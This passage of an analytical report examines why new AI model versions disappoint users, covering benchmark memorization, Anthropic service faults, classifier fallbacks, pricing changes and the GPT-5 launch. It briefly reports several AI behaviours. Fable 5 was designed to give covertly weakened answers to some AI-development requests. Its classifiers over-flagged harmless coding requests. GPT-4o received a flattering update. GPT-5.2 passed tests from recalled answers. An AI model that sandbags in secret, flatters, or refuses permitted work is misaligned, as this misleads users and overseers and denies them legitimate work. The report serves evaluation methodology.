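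The other reason was that some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so in one case from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model did this for.

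A model can use memory to pass a test that it could hardly pass by reading the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled this parameter from a later release of the software. These 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31, and earlier models may have solved some of them the same way. Still, a gain of a few points was hard to interpret by then.

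Contamination of this kind distorts a comparison of versions only if one version has memorized more than the other. Expert regrading would not catch the problem, because the project's maintainers have already accepted the memorized fixes.

Training can also raise a score without the model memorizing answers. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, on research for a July 2026 workshop, describes a test of whether such gains carry over to other tasks. The researchers wrote three kinds of task based on Django, a web framework that supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified: write a missing method, finish a partly written one, and repair a broken one. They tested open models that had improved greatly on SWE-bench after extra training for it. On the three Django tasks and a set of contest problems, these models got worse more often than they got better, and none improved on all four. Models that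 JetBrains trained on one of the Django tasks became much better at that task but did not reliably improve on the other two.

Unfamiliar code can't explain the divergence, since the tasks came from the same project. The format might explain part of it, because models trained for SWE-bench learn to work in many steps with tools, while the Django tasks counted only the first attempt at a single method. The models JetBrains names are also far smaller than the leading ones, whose training covers a much wider range of work. The study shows that a benchmark gain can fail to transfer, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the gain from one Claude or GPT version to the next fails to transfer.

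### Faults in the service

Users can have problems with a good model because the company serves it badly. When this happens, complaints tend to start on a date when no new model came out, come from only some users, and concern old versions as well as new ones.

Anthropic has published accounts of two such periods. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

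| Fault | Dates | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | August 5 to September 4, 2025, with the last repairs later that month | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person |
| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug that could discard the likeliest next word | Late August to September 4 or 12, 2025, depending on the model | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |
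| Lower default effort in Claude Code | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | A model that seemed less intelligent |
| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Worse code |

Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault also affected too few requests to be visible in an average score. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and peaked at 16% in the worst hour. Suppose the model solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% when requests go to the wrong server. At the peak, the average would fall by 3.2 points, and a test would need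 about 2,600 attempts before the fault began and as many after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At 0.8%, the average would fall by 0.16 points, and the test would need about a million attempts in each period.

Individual users could see the problem much more clearly, because the routing tended to send a person's follow-up requests to the same wrong server. An affected user would have seen failures double, while a colleague noticed nothing.

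The 2026 complaints began in early March, and at first Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use. Two unrelated internal experiments had hidden the bug that deleted reasoning. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic's tests did show slightly lower intelligence at the new default effort setting, but the company wrongly judged that users would accept this in return for shorter waits.

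Users therefore twice noticed real faults that the company's tests had missed. But this doesn't show that complaints are a reliable sign of a fault, because Anthropic wrote these accounts when it had found something to explain, and there is no count of the times when complaints rose and nothing was wrong. Complaints could rise without a fault, since Arena voters became harder to please even when the models stayed the same. A surge of complaints is still a good reason to run tests on the service that customers use.

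Where those tests run also matters. In 2026 the faults were in Claude Code and related products, so the same model called directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other software) was unaffected. Running the same tasks both ways would have pointed to the harness as the source. In 2025 the API had the faults too, so a cloud provider such as Amazon would have been a better comparison, because the routing error there never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

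The short-answer instruction went out on the same day as Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared the new version's first four days with Opus 4.6 the week before was comparing different instructions as well as different models.

### A different model from the one tested

Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that climbed the arena leaderboard. The mismatch was subtler with Claude Fable 5, because users got the tested model for most requests and an older model for the rest.

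Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organizations, and as Fable 5, for everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. If a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Through the API, the request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions.

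A small share of requests can account for a large share of an upgrade. R&D World (2026) lists scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a text terminal, of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The gain over Opus 4.8 would have been 5.3 points without the classifiers, but Fable 5 users got 1.6 points, about 30% of that. Some of the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic (2026) states in the system card for both products that it tested Mythos 5 in some evaluations and Fable 5 in others, so a buyer has to check which product a score belongs to.

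How evaluators count refusals also matters. According to the article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The same choice changed the score on the firm's overall index by only 0.22 points. The overall score could therefore have matched an accountant's experience of the model but not a chemist's.

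For about a day, one of the restrictions was also invisible. The system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that this affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic and that Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible after researchers protested. So small a share can't explain widespread disappointment, but a researcher who trains models might have run into the limit every day and concluded that the new version was poor.

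The classifiers then changed while the model's name stayed the same. When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after its suspension, it had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company Mercor repeated its benchmarks, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the results:

| Test | June release | July release |
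|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from system records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

On the two software tests together, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Mercor attributes this to the classifier, but that is an inference, because Mercor doesn't report how often Opus 4.8 took over. The inference is plausible, since searching system records for faults can resemble searching for security holes, and results on the professional tasks barely changed.

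This complicates Hua's study of the suspension, which compared merge rates with and without access to Fable 5. Some code that developers credited to Fable 5 after July 1 may have come from Opus 4.8, which would make the two models look more alike. In August, an update instead eased restrictions for a different group of users, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

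A fall in quality confined to a few subjects suggests that a fallback model wrote some of the answers, and the product's records can confirm this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules, under which the app shows a notice when it switches and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a classifier flags the fifth message of a 40-message job, Opus may handle the remaining 36 messages, yet the job counts as one session with a fallback. Text in a file or a search result can also trigger the switch. A study of versions should therefore record which model wrote each answer and report results both with fallbacks, to show what customers get, and without them, to measure the model itself.

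### Reactions to change itself

People build habits around a model, and some grow fond of it, so a replacement can disappoint them even if it does their work just as well. These complaints come mainly from heavy users of the old version, who talk more about what they have lost than about failed tasks.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu at the same time. Many users protested, for several reasons. ChatGPT now used a router, software that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each request, and the router broke down for part of the launch period. Sam Altman said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Other users had become attached to GPT-4o and described its removal as the loss of a friend. GPT-5 also wrote in a cooler, terser tone, which users could dislike even if they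 had no attachment to the old model.

OpenAI repaired the router, gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers within days, and made GPT-5 warmer about a week after the launch. These changes came so close together that the timing of complaints can't show which cause mattered most. A planned comparison could have separated them, because each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Who prefers the old version | With version names hidden | Over the following weeks |
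|---|---|---|---|
| Router fault | Anyone whose hard questions went to the fast model | Preference remains while the fault lasts | Ends with the repair |
| Attachment | Long-standing users of GPT-4o | Preference weakens, unless they recognize its style | Fades slowly, if at all |
| Tone | New and long-standing users | Preference remains | Remains until the tone changes |

The demand for GPT-4o's return was good evidence that some people valued it, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 did their tasks worse, especially since OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Still, tone is part of a model's usefulness to someone who wants conversation or encouragement, so an analyst who dismissed every complaint about tone as nostalgia would miss a real loss of usefulness.

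### Speed, price and usage limits

A new model can produce better work and still be less useful overall because it is slower, more expensive or subject to tighter usage limits. In that case, people rate individual pieces of work at least as highly as before but finish fewer of them, and they complain about waiting, bills or limits.

Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 and used up a subscriber's allowance twice as fast. Suppose a weekly allowance covers 100 tasks with the old version, which succeeds at 75%, and 50 tasks with the new one, which succeeds at 90%. A subscriber who switches completely would finish 45 tasks a week instead of 75, and could truthfully call the new version less useful even though it is better at every task. Using it only for hard tasks would avoid much of the loss. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 the best public model but said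 its speed and price were often reasons not to use it.

The terms of access also kept changing. At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans until June 22 and planned to charge separately for it after that. From July 20, the more expensive plans included it for up to half of their usage limits, while subscribers to the cheaper plans had to buy credits (Willison, 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). Practitioners surveyed about Fable 5 in June and in late July would have been judging it under different terms.

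A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut its charge for rereading stored text by 75%.

Usage limits can also change by accident. In spring 2026, some Claude Code users reported that their allowances were running out unusually fast. Anthropic believes the cause was the bug that deleted the model's reasoning, which made the model perform worse and also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

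The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to explain by price and speed, because the model was cheaper and faster than its predecessor in Arena's coding sessions.

### A decision procedure

The checks can share one set of tests. The main practical difficulty is that companies withdraw old versions, so a team should save a sample of its own tasks and the old version's results on them before it upgrades.

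1. **Rerun the old version through the same harness.** Run both versions on the saved tasks on the same day, by the route that users take, with the same effort setting, and record which model wrote each answer. If the old version now does worse than it did before, suspect the service or the harness. If the new version leads on public benchmarks but not on the saved tasks, its score may be inflated, or the team's tasks may be too easy to show the gain. With 100 tasks and one run each, only a fall of about 17 points from 80% would show up reliably, so smaller faults need repeated runs.
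2. **Hide the version names.** Have people use both versions under neutral labels, in random order, with the same limits. If they no longer prefer the old version, its name or the new one's reputation was probably influencing them. Record cost and waiting time separately, and ask about them in a separate question.
3. **Repeat after some weeks.** Six weeks is a reasonable interval, given the lag in Cursor's study. If the preference for the old version has faded, people were probably still learning to use the new one. If it persists, and the records show no faults or fallbacks, the new version really is less useful to these people for this work.
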